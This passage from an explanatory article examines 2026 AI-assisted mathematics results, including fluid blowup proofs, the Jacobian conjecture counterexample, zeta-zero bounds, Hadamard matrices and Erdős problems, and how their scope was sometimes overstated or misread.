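The starting velocity must contain all the packets. For the same gradient, a finer ripple has a lower speed, and each packet can start extremely weak because it grows so much during its stage. OpenAI chose the scales so that the infinitely many starting ripples add up to a smooth velocity.

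Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used a similar mechanism in their forced Euler blowup, in which one layer of spinning fluid amplifies a smaller one. OpenAI's Euler paper cites that work. In a post on the forced results of September, Tao noted that the fine waves in this approach barely affect the coarser ones that amplify them, so the steps can be repeated.

Friction would ruin this chain. It damps ripples at a rate proportional to the square of their frequency, so a very fine ripple placed in the starting velocity would die out long before it was needed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction avoids this problem by using an outside force, which statement C allows, to start each pulse when it is needed.

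On 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) gave another proof of unforced Euler blowup, with a Lean version, in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*. Neither Euler proof decides statement A or B, because both statements are about fluids with friction.

### Unforced blowup with friction

Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations the same day, also with a Lean version and heavy use of AI. Tao describes it as following one of the routes that experts had expected to work. This route is to compute an approximate solution that is "discretely self-similar", meaning that it repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

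The equations permit such a flow because of the rescaling that Lei and Ren used. Any unforced solution becomes another solution if all distances shrink by a factor λ, all speeds are multiplied by λ and the motion runs λ² times as fast. A discretely self-similar flow that collapses towards a point stays the same under this rescaling for one particular λ greater than 1. If λ = 2, the pattern reappears at half the size and twice the speed whenever the time left falls to a quarter of what it was. With four minutes left, the first cycle would take three minutes, the second 45 seconds and the third about 11 seconds. Infinitely many cycles fit into the four minutes, and the speed grows without limit.

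Such a flow is periodic when time is measured logarithmically and the shrinking is scaled away. *Large forward discretely self-similar solutions to the two-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) uses the same description for flows that spread out instead of collapsing, and finds a period of 2 log λ. A simpler idea, which goes back to Jean Leray in the 1930s, was to look for a collapsing flow that keeps exactly the same shape. Lei and Ren note that later theorems showed that, under fairly general conditions, the only such flow has zero velocity everywhere. Those theorems do not cover a flow whose shape changes during each cycle and returns at the end.

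A computer can find only an approximate flow, which leaves a small error when substituted into the equations. The same difficulty arises in finding √2. If we start with the approximation 1.4, we need a correction v such that (1.4 + v)² = 2, which rearranges to v = (0.04 − v²)/2.8. If v is between −0.02 and 0.02, the right-hand side is between 0.0141 and 0.0143, so it stays within the same range. It also hardly changes when v does, so applying the formula repeatedly brings any two guesses in that range together. This proves that an exact solution exists within 0.02 of the approximation, even though we haven't computed all its digits.

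For a fluid, the correction is a flow. The proof needs bounds on the error of the computed flow and on how strongly the equations amplify small changes to that flow. If the error is small enough compared with the amplification, an exact solution exists near the computed flow. In the forced problem, the solver can treat the error as the force, provided the error is smooth. Without a force, the correction has to remove the error completely.

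### How the two blowups differ

Specialists classify blowups by how fast the maximum speed grows. In a Type I blowup, it is at most a constant times τ^(−1/2), the rate that the rescaling gives any self-repeating flow of this kind. In a Type II blowup, it grows faster. Lei and Ren describe Alpöge and Buckmaster's blowup as Type I and OpenAI's as Type II. In their version of OpenAI's flow, the speed grows at least like τ^(−(1+δ)/2), with δ below 1/200.

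The two formulas differ by at most about 3.5% when a millionth of the time is left, but the ratio between them keeps growing. OpenAI's flow therefore never becomes a magnified copy of an earlier state, so it cannot be discretely self-similar.

The two flows must also differ in shape. Earlier theorems, which Constantin and colleagues cite, rule out Type I blowup in flows that are symmetric about an axis. An unforced flow is analytic, so a symmetric core of any size would make the whole flow symmetric. The November flow therefore cannot have a symmetric core like OpenAI's, and the theorem by Constantin and colleagues does not apply to it.

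Lei and Ren describe the November result as blowup from smooth data without a force. Statement A covers every smooth starting velocity that fades fast enough at large distances, so a blowup from one of these velocities refutes it. Of the three combinations possible before September, only the one in which A is false and C is true remains, and C holds even with zero force.

Refuting B takes a further argument. OpenAI could place a copy of its flow in every cube because the force confined each copy. Without a force, a flow with friction spreads at once. Its velocity is analytic, so it cannot be zero throughout any region, and copies in neighbouring cubes would disturb each other.

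In outline, the unforced Navier–Stokes proof uses nothing from OpenAI's forced one. It has no symmetric vortex, ring of pulses or force to remove. The approach also predates OpenAI's result. According to an abstract that theHigherGeometer posted, Buckmaster gave a talk in July on turning high-precision numerical solutions into proofs of self-similar blowup. The talk dealt with interval arithmetic, in which the computer works with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values, so rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

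In September, Tao called this route the more "mainstream" one while discussing a new candidate for an Euler blowup. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had found the candidate by training a neural network to satisfy the equations, but they had not yet proved that there is an exact solution near it.

The news that forced flows can blow up may still have encouraged people to look for breakdown instead of smoothness, though an outline of the proof would not show this influence. The forced variant is more clearly connected to the Euler problem, where OpenAI's unforced proof relies on much the same kind of amplification as the forced work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

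## Special cases of famous conjectures and simplified models in physics

The outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem was easy to overlook. The people who announced several other AI results stated the limits openly, but each result still carries the name of a larger problem. The logical link between the result and the larger problem varies.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes n numbers and returns n numbers, each computed by a polynomial. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) → (u − v², v), which recovers the original pair. The Jacobian determinant of a map is the determinant of the square table of its outputs' partial derivatives. It measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions near a point. Where it is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places.

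If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse is true. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map of n complex variables whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. In other words, a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can be undone as a whole. The one-variable case is easy because only a straight line has a constant slope.

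On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a map of three variables that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Its three outputs are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

A blind search for such a map was hopeless. Terence Tao counted 1,299 equations that a typical map of this degree would have to satisfy, with only 120 adjustable coefficients in each polynomial. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which Tao published on his blog two days after the announcement, explains why a solution exists anyway. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different roots, so there are three ways to split it back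 into a linear and a quadratic factor. But if we know one splitting, and the root of the linear factor is not also a root of the quadratic, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor after a small change to the cubic, because the roots have barely moved. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally. Tao reduced the problem to three free variables by fixing the scale of the factors and one coefficient of the product. Surprisingly, polynomials alone can describe all the permitted pairs of factors, and Tao had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for this.

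A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in any dimension gives one in every higher dimension. If a fourth variable w is added to Alpöge's map and the new map leaves w unchanged, the Jacobian determinant is still −2, and three points with the same w still map to the same point. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) uses this step to cover every dimension from three up, and also constructs higher-dimensional examples that do not arise by adding unchanged variables.

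The same step shows that the conjecture in dimension n + 1 implies the conjecture in dimension n. The two-dimensional case is therefore the weakest nontrivial one and the hardest to refute. A counterexample in two dimensions would have refuted the conjecture in every dimension above one. Alpöge's counterexample implies nothing about two dimensions, because there is no general way to remove a variable.

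*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives a concrete example of the difference between two and three dimensions. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, wanted to see how someone could have found Alpöge's map without AI. No output of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. Since x + x²y factors as x(1 + xy), any map that has it as an output and has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant is a counterexample. In two dimensions no such map exists, because x + x²y has degree 3 and a 1955 theorem of Magnus guarantees an inverse whenever one of the outputs has prime degree. In three dimensions van den Essen tried x + x²y + x³z, made the simplest choice at each later step, and arrived by hand at essentially Alpöge's map. It then turned out that x + x²y itself can be part of a three-dimensional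 counterexample.

The two-dimensional case is restrictive in other ways too. As Gao notes, Moh verified the conjecture in two dimensions for all maps of degree up to 100, while Alpöge's map has degree 7.

Alpöge announced the result as "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false", which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces along with the map. The announcement is accurate if the conjecture covers every dimension, as Keller's version did. But Ludwig Kraus had posed the two-dimensional problem in 1884, and some specialists used the name for that problem alone. Liu describes it as the one experts mostly care about. A 2015 book quoted on the Harvard Mathematics Department's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* page reported that people widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions and suspected it was false in higher ones. Alpöge confirmed that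 suspicion, but the two-dimensional case is still open.

Press reports differed in whether they explained that the counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, wrote in Fortune that a model had "resolved a problem that had tortured mathematicians since 1939" and did not mention dimension two. Smithsonian Magazine explained the limit, as did the mathematician Melissa Lee in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, where she called the two-dimensional case the original conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, made no claim about two dimensions.

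Mathematicians disagreed about how important the answer was. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London called it a "pretty big deal" and probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role so far. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought that one counterexample mattered much less than a proof would have, and that it mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials". He wanted to learn something from the answer, and on the first day there was little to learn. Within four days, however, Tao and David Speyer had both explained how the map works, which made this objection much weaker. The counterexample also disproves the Dixmier conjecture, which concerns algebras that arise in quantum mechanics, in dimension three and above, because that conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture in the same dimension.

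### Two thirds of the zeta function's zeros

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s. When s is a real number greater than 1, the function's value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends the function to almost all other complex numbers. Its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that these remaining zeros all have real part exactly 1/2 and so lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

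Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, but mathematicians have proved that some of them do. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many do, and Selberg showed in 1942 that these make up a positive share of the total. Levinson raised the proven share to a third in 1974, and by 2020 it had reached 5/12, or about 41.7%. In August 2026, Alpöge and Furman raised it to 67.25% in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. They credit Claude with discovering and writing the argument, which they verified. The zeros they count are also simple, meaning that near such a zero ρ the function behaves like a multiple of s − ρ, not like (s − ρ)² or a higher power.

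#### Why a share is not enough

Because there are infinitely many zeros, the share that lies on the line is defined as a limit. One counts the zeros up to some height T in the complex plane, finds the fraction on the line, and lets T grow. A share of 100% in this sense can still leave infinitely many exceptions. For example, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but only 1,000 up to a million and a million up to a trillion, so the share of whole numbers that are not squares tends to 100%.

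Zeros off the line could be just as rare. Suppose there were about √T of them up to height T. Up to a height of one trillion, there would be a million exceptions among about four trillion zeros. The share on the line would still tend to 100%, but a single exception would make the Riemann hypothesis false. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* noted in August that even 100% would not have earned the million-dollar prize.

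Alpöge and Furman state a further limit of the method. The proof uses facts about the zeta function that also hold for certain related functions, some of which have zeros off their critical lines. No argument from those facts alone could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it would also prove a false statement about the related functions. Tao's altered fluid equation ruled out a class of Navier–Stokes proofs in the same way.

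#### How the bound works

The August theorem is a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis in the strict sense, because Hugh Montgomery had already derived the two-thirds figure from the hypothesis in 1973. The last step of that derivation is short. Count N zeros in some range, with a zero of multiplicity m (one that behaves like (s − ρ)ᵐ) counting m times. If we list each distinct zero once, then:

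1. The multiplicities add up to N.
2. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Montgomery showed that their squares add up to at most about 4N/3.
3. The quantity 2m − m² is 1 for a simple zero, 0 for a double one and negative for all others. Its sum is therefore no more than the number of simple zeros.
4. That sum is at least about 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3, so at least two thirds of the zeros are simple.

Montgomery calculated the figure in the second step from primes, without any hypothesis. He needed the hypothesis to translate the result into information about zeros, because a zero off the line can contribute a negative amount to the relevant sum. Claude's argument instead organizes the contributions into a large matrix, where each zero on the line adds a positive piece and each pair off the line adds at most one positive direction along with a negative one. An inequality about such matrices then yields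 2N/3 again without any hypothesis, this time for zeros that are both simple and on the line.

Most of the ingredients were old. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derived the same bound from a paper by Bombieri and one by Murty and Zaharescu, and asked whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) gives a more direct argument. It also shows that more than 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) raised that figure slightly.

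#### What people said, and what happened next

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Anthropic did not present the theorem as a solution. It wrote that Claude "didn't succeed" at the task and that the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford praised the announcement's restraint. He thought the work contained a real new idea but saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis.

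Some coverage was less precise. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) called the result a major improvement on "decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis", which readers could easily take to mean that a proof was closer. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) called the result a breakthrough in its headline and explained further down that Claude had not proved the hypothesis.

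Alpöge, again working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself on 20 November 2026. Every zero that the August theorem was about is therefore on the line. Montgomery's two-thirds bound for simple zeros and a later bound of 67.92%, both of which had assumed the hypothesis, now hold unconditionally. The August theorem, a record about three months earlier, now follows from older work and the new proof. Scientific American had been right in August that the theorem brought the hypothesis no closer, but readers could not infer from this how soon a proof would come by another route.

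### One size of Hadamard matrix

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Its order is the number of rows. The smallest interesting example has order 2, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Any order above 2 must be a multiple of 4. Flipping the signs of whole columns can make every entry in the first row +1 without changing how often rows agree. If the order is n, every other row then has +1 in n/2 places. If two of these rows both have +1 in k columns, they also both have −1 in k columns, so they agree in 2k places. This must equal n/2, so n = 4k.

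The Hadamard conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order that is a multiple of 4. Many construction methods are known, including one that doubles the order of any existing matrix, but together they don't cover every multiple of 4. After a matrix of order 428 was constructed in 2005, the smallest order without a known matrix was 668. On 12 August 2026 Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, assisted by Claude, announced matrices of order 668 and of the other eleven orders below 2,000 for which none was known. According to Liu, four other mathematicians later analysed the structure of these matrices.

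Anyone can verify the result directly, because a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in the order-668 matrix almost instantly. But the matrix proves the conjecture only for that order and for those that follow from it by methods such as doubling. Even with all twelve settled, infinitely many orders remain open, the smallest of which is now at least 2,000.

A proof that no matrix of order 668 exists would have refuted the conjecture, just as one map refuted Keller's. It would also have been far harder to obtain than a matrix, since there are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many for a computer ever to try. The practical way to settle an order is therefore to find a matrix, but finding matrices one order at a time cannot prove the conjecture.

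Single orders make convenient test questions for AI systems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check, and gives finding a Hadamard matrix of an unresolved order as an example of a suitable task. The task is only to find a matrix of that one order. A system that finds one has fully solved the benchmark problem, but the Hadamard conjecture, which makes the problem interesting, is still open.

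### Simplified equations in physics

Physicists routinely drop a term from an equation, assume a symmetry or set a quantity to zero, hoping the simpler problem keeps the feature they want to understand. Sometimes the simplification restricts the question to certain situations, as in OpenAI's February 2026 result on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists predict the outcomes of particle collisions from quantities called scattering amplitudes, and the calculations grow quickly with the number of particles, so a short formula is valuable. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for "single-minus" amplitudes, in which one gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others relative to its direction of motion. The human authors then verified it. The formula is a special case because it covers only some of the ways in which the particles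 can move.

A simpler problem can also serve as a warm-up. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, the physicist Alex Lupsasca describes a test of GPT-5 Pro on waves around a rotating black hole. Lupsasca had found hidden symmetries in the equation for waves that do not change with time or with the angle around the axis. These symmetries can explain why a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole. When asked for the symmetries, GPT-5 Pro, which did not have access to that work, reasoned for five minutes and wrongly answered that there were none of interest.

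Lupsasca then started a new session and asked about the same equation with the black hole's mass and spin set to zero, which leaves flat space. The model found the symmetries in about ten minutes. When Lupsasca repeated the original question in that session, the model answered correctly in 18 minutes.

The flat and black-hole problems are equivalent, although solving an equation with two quantities set to zero does not generally solve the full equation. Let r be the distance coordinate, x the cosine of the angle from the spin axis, M the mass and a the spin. In the new coordinates defined by ρ² = (r² − 2Mr + a²)(1 − x²) and z = (r − M)x, the black-hole equation outside the horizon becomes exactly the flat one, and the flat equation's symmetries carry over. The flat version was easier only because its symmetries are familiar. Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up mattered. This is plausible,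 but the account describes only one attempt with the warm-up and one without, so the first failure may have been bad luck.

In fluid dynamics, AI has been applied to simpler problems that are not equivalent to the original. In September 2025 Google DeepMind and university researchers, including Tristan Buckmaster, announced that they had found unstable singularities in three simpler relatives of the Navier–Stokes equations. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* lists them as the three-dimensional Euler equations in a bounded region, the porous medium equation and the Boussinesq equations. A singularity is a point at which some quantity in the flow becomes infinite. A stable singularity still forms if the starting flow changes slightly, whereas an unstable one may disappear after the smallest change.

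This makes unstable singularities very hard to find in a simulation, where rounding errors constantly disturb the flow. The team instead trained a neural network to represent the whole solution at once. At each step they measured how far its output was from satisfying the equations, then adjusted the network to reduce the error, until they reached a precision far beyond what is normal in machine learning. Ching-Yao Lai of Stanford University, a team member, told Physics World that nobody had found an unstable singularity numerically in an incompressible fluid before.

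The team practised on simpler equations because some researchers suspected that any Navier–Stokes singularity would have to be unstable, so a method that could find only stable ones might never succeed. Friction can remove a singularity of the Euler equations, but a stronger one might survive, so the team also studied how strong the singularities were. Physics World described the work as significant progress towards the Millennium Prize problem. This was a reasonable description of the method, but none of the singularities settled any of the problem's four official statements.

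Pedram Hassanzadeh, a fluid dynamics expert at the University of Chicago who was not involved, called an Euler singularity "a big achievement" but not a surprising one. Nothing in a real fluid becomes infinite, so Hassanzadeh takes a singularity as a sign that an equation leaves out some physics. Physicists already knew that the Euler equations leave out viscosity. They cared about whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which include it, describe the real world completely.

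The general approach eventually worked for the Navier–Stokes equations, in Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof of November 2026. By Hassanzadeh's reasoning, their unforced blowup means that these equations, too, are missing some physics near such a singularity. Results about the simpler equations could not show this.

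## Erdős problems and the pull of the easiest reading

In the physics cases, people knew they had simplified the equation. But people solving Paul Erdős's problems have often announced a proof and only later learned that they had answered an easier question than the one he probably meant.

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and left open questions in many of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website, ErdosProblems.com, to collect the questions and track the answers. Each problem has a page with a short statement, a status such as "open" or "solved", and a discussion thread. The site made it much easier to find a problem to work on. It also gave AI developers hundreds of short questions that they could give a model in a single batch.

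### What "open" means on the list

Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 open problems among the 1,105 on the site at the end of October 2025. "Open" here means only that neither Bloom nor the site's other contributors know of a solution, so experts may never have tried the problem. Erdős's questions are scattered across many disorganized sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on some that already had answers. Bubeck and colleagues found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

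Some answers are hard to recognise. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of problem 1089, which two mathematicians answered in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980, is nearly identical to a question in the 2012 exam that China used to choose its olympiad team.

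The wording can also be at fault. Erdős often posed the same question in several papers, sometimes with different conditions. If he left out a condition in one of them, the website may accurately copy a question he never meant to ask. A short statement can also depend on a convention that specialists take for granted and other readers don't know.

The label "open" therefore covers problems of very different difficulty. Joseph Myers listed several kinds in a Lean forum discussion, archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Some "unsolved" problems already have a published solution, some follow almost immediately from a known result, and some have never had much attention. Others are much easier as literally stated than as intended, but a small change to the statement would rule out the easy argument and keep the intended idea.

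### Problem 124: a version that allows the number 1

The problem that prompted this discussion is about sums of powers of a few different bases, each at least 3. A sum can include each power of each base at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 100 = 3⁴ + 3¹ + 4². The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of this kind.

If the bases are too large, there are too few powers to form all the sums needed. Erdős therefore required that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

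The two versions of the problem differ in which powers are allowed:

- **The easier version** allows every power, including d⁰ = 1.
- **The harder version** allows only powers from some exponent k upwards, where k can be any whole number from 1 up. It also requires that no number greater than 1 divides all the bases. Otherwise the answer would be no, since even bases, for example, would give only even sums.

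Burr, Erdős and colleagues posed the harder version in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). Erdős posed the easier one by himself, in two collections of problems published in 1997, the year after he died.

In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician working with the company Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for writing Lean proofs. Within hours it had proved the easier version. The proof relies on a known result called Brown's criterion, which is easiest to understand with coins. If you can pay every whole amount up to S with the coins you have, then adding a coin worth at most S + 1 lets you pay every whole amount up to S plus the new coin's value. So if your smallest coin is worth 1, and each later one is worth at most 1 more than all the earlier ones together, you can pay any whole amount.

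The powers of the bases pass this test. Let x be any power on the list that is greater than 1.

1. For a base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers 1, d, d², …, dᵐ⁻¹ add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1).
2. Since dᵐ is at least x, this sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding the sums for all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
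4. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the smaller powers, as Brown's criterion requires.

This proves that every positive whole number is a sum of the required kind, which is more than the problem asked for. But the argument works only if 1 is one of the available numbers. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 and no zeroth powers, the available numbers begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum equals 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Solving the harder version requires showing that such gaps eventually stop, and the coin argument gives no way to do that.

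Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, asked on the forum for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was the right one, and for someone to search the literature for an earlier solution. He wanted both checks done "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom confirmed the same day that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version in at least one source. But it was the easier of two versions, and the solution appeared not to address the harder one. Bloom compared the problem's difficulty to that of a mathematical competition problem. It had been open for almost 30 years, but he doubted that anyone had seriously thought about it, and he had not done so himself when he copied it onto the site.

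We can't be sure which version Erdős meant to ask in 1997. Terence Tao's explanation, which readers discussed on Hacker News, was that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Bloom also thought it possible that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it, but called this pure speculation and pointed to weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its four authors may have missed it, in which case Erdős could have asked the easier question intentionally. The problem's importance does not depend on which version he meant, because a question that a short, standard argument settles is easy even if Erdős meant to ask it.

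Press coverage made the result sound grander. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* explained that the system had solved a weaker variant, but only in the text, not in the headline. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the entry for this problem in its collection of open problems written in Lean, now has a separate formal statement for each version.

### Problem 728: a missing upper limit

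Problem 728 is about factorials. Recall that n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The question concerns three numbers a, b and n for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

The gap, a + b − n, is the amount by which a + b exceeds n. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2. The left side is then 604,800 and the right side is 7,257,600, which is exactly 12 times as large.

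Erdős showed in 1968 that if a! · b! divides n!, then a + b − n is at most a constant times log n. In 1975, he, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus asked what happens when n! is multiplied by (a + b − n)!, which makes divisibility easier.

The website's statement was vague and, as Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* notes, gave a trivial version of the problem because it set no suitable upper limit on the gap. It asked for a gap larger than a constant times log n, with a and b each at least some fixed fraction of n. We can meet those conditions by setting a = n. Both sides then equal n! · b!, so the left side divides the right, and the gap is b. With a = b = n = 1,000, the gap is 1,000, while log n is about 7.

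In the version that people settled on, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there should be infinitely many examples in which the gap is between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, with a and b still at least a fixed fraction of n. Setting a = n no longer works, because the gap would then be b, which exceeds C₂ log n once n is large.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records how this version emerged. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the website's statement, but nobody was sure it was the intended one. People on the problem's discussion thread agreed to count it as a partial result and worked out how the problem should be stated. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to cover that version. Its reply was yes, and on 6 January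 Aristotle produced a formal proof.

People briefly thought that the second proof had relied on someone else's mathematical observation, but Barreto explained that it had not, and Tao vouched for this. KoishiChan, a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature and found none for this one. Sothanaphan therefore describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

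The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The original condition then becomes the requirement that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k), the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k, divides C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. In the example above, m is 5 and k is 2, and 21 divides 252.

We only need to compare how often each prime p divides the two numbers. Kummer proved that the count for the larger number is the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. For example, when m = 5, adding 101 to itself in binary involves two carries, and the larger number, 252, is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The prime p can divide the smaller number many times only if a high power of p divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k. For primes above 2k, there are always enough carries. For the smaller primes, a typical large m produces many carries,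 and a very high power of p rarely divides one of k consecutive numbers. Counting the exceptions shows that, for any large M, some m between M and 2M works for every prime at once.

The example with a = n shows that the question needed an upper limit to be worth asking. Still, the forum's members fixed the wording only after seeing a proof, so they could be accused of raising the standard after it had been met. It would have been better to agree on the wording first, without looking at what the system could prove. The second attempt took only two days, which suggests that the first fell short more because of the vague wording than because of any lack of ability.

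Liu calls the problem minor and says it was solved with known methods. Carl Pomerance, whose 2015 paper used a similar strategy, confirmed on 11 January that a modified version of his argument would give a similar result. Tao noticed that the AI's method also works for much larger gaps, up to about e^(c√(log n)) for a small constant c. This bound eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log n, so the method can prove more than even the corrected version of the problem requires.

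### Seven hundred problems at once

Cases like these become public because somebody announces a success, so they give little idea of how often a system misreads a problem. Google DeepMind measured this by giving all 700 Erdős problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, in December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

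Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language. One part of the system generates a solution, a second checks it for errors, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the second part approves a solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it labeled potentially correct. Mathematicians spent about two weeks narrowing these down, and specialists then examined the remaining ones.

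| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct under some reading | 63 |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 |
| Correct on the intended question and apparently new, at least in part | 4 (at first 5) |

The remaining 12 of the 212 answers were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 that people could grade, 137 had fundamental errors. Another 50 were technically correct but solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. These 50 made up nearly four in five of the technically correct answers.

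Published summaries of the study give different numbers of new solutions. The case study's abstract gives five new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. The five were for problems 652, 654, 935, 1040 and 1051. The team later moved 935 to the group with earlier solutions, which leaves four new and nine old. The later paper by Feng and colleagues uses these figures, as do Liu and the news article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. The February revision of the case study records the change, but its abstract still gives five. Two of the four new solutions, those for 654 and 1040, are partial, so Aletheia found complete new solutions to only two of the 700 problems, 652 and 1051.

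Percentages can mislead in the same way. The team's reported success rate of 6.5% is 13 out of the 200 graded answers. Those 13 are just under 2% of all 700 problems, and the four new results are about 0.6%.

The team made modest claims for these results, rating the solutions to 652, 654 and 1040 as having negligible novelty and the one to 1051 as having minor novelty. None of the four would make a research paper by itself, though people and AI systems later generalised the solution to 1051 enough to make one.

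Problem 654 shows how hard it can be to tell a new result from a missing condition. It asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing half the points on the horizontal axis, at positions ±2ʲ, and half on the vertical axis, at positions ±3ᵏ. Every point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ on the horizontal axis, so its distances to that half of the points coincide in pairs, and the same holds with the axes swapped. No point has more than about three quarters of n different distances. No four of the points lie on a circle, because a circle meets each axis at most twice, and a circle through four of the points would require a power of 2 to equal a power of 3.

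In papers from 1987 and 1990, however, the question had an extra condition, that no three points lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's arrangement. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong. The team counted 654 as a partial solution, which seems fair, since Erdős did pose the question without the condition in 1997. But someone who thought he had forgotten the condition could reasonably have put 654 among the 50.

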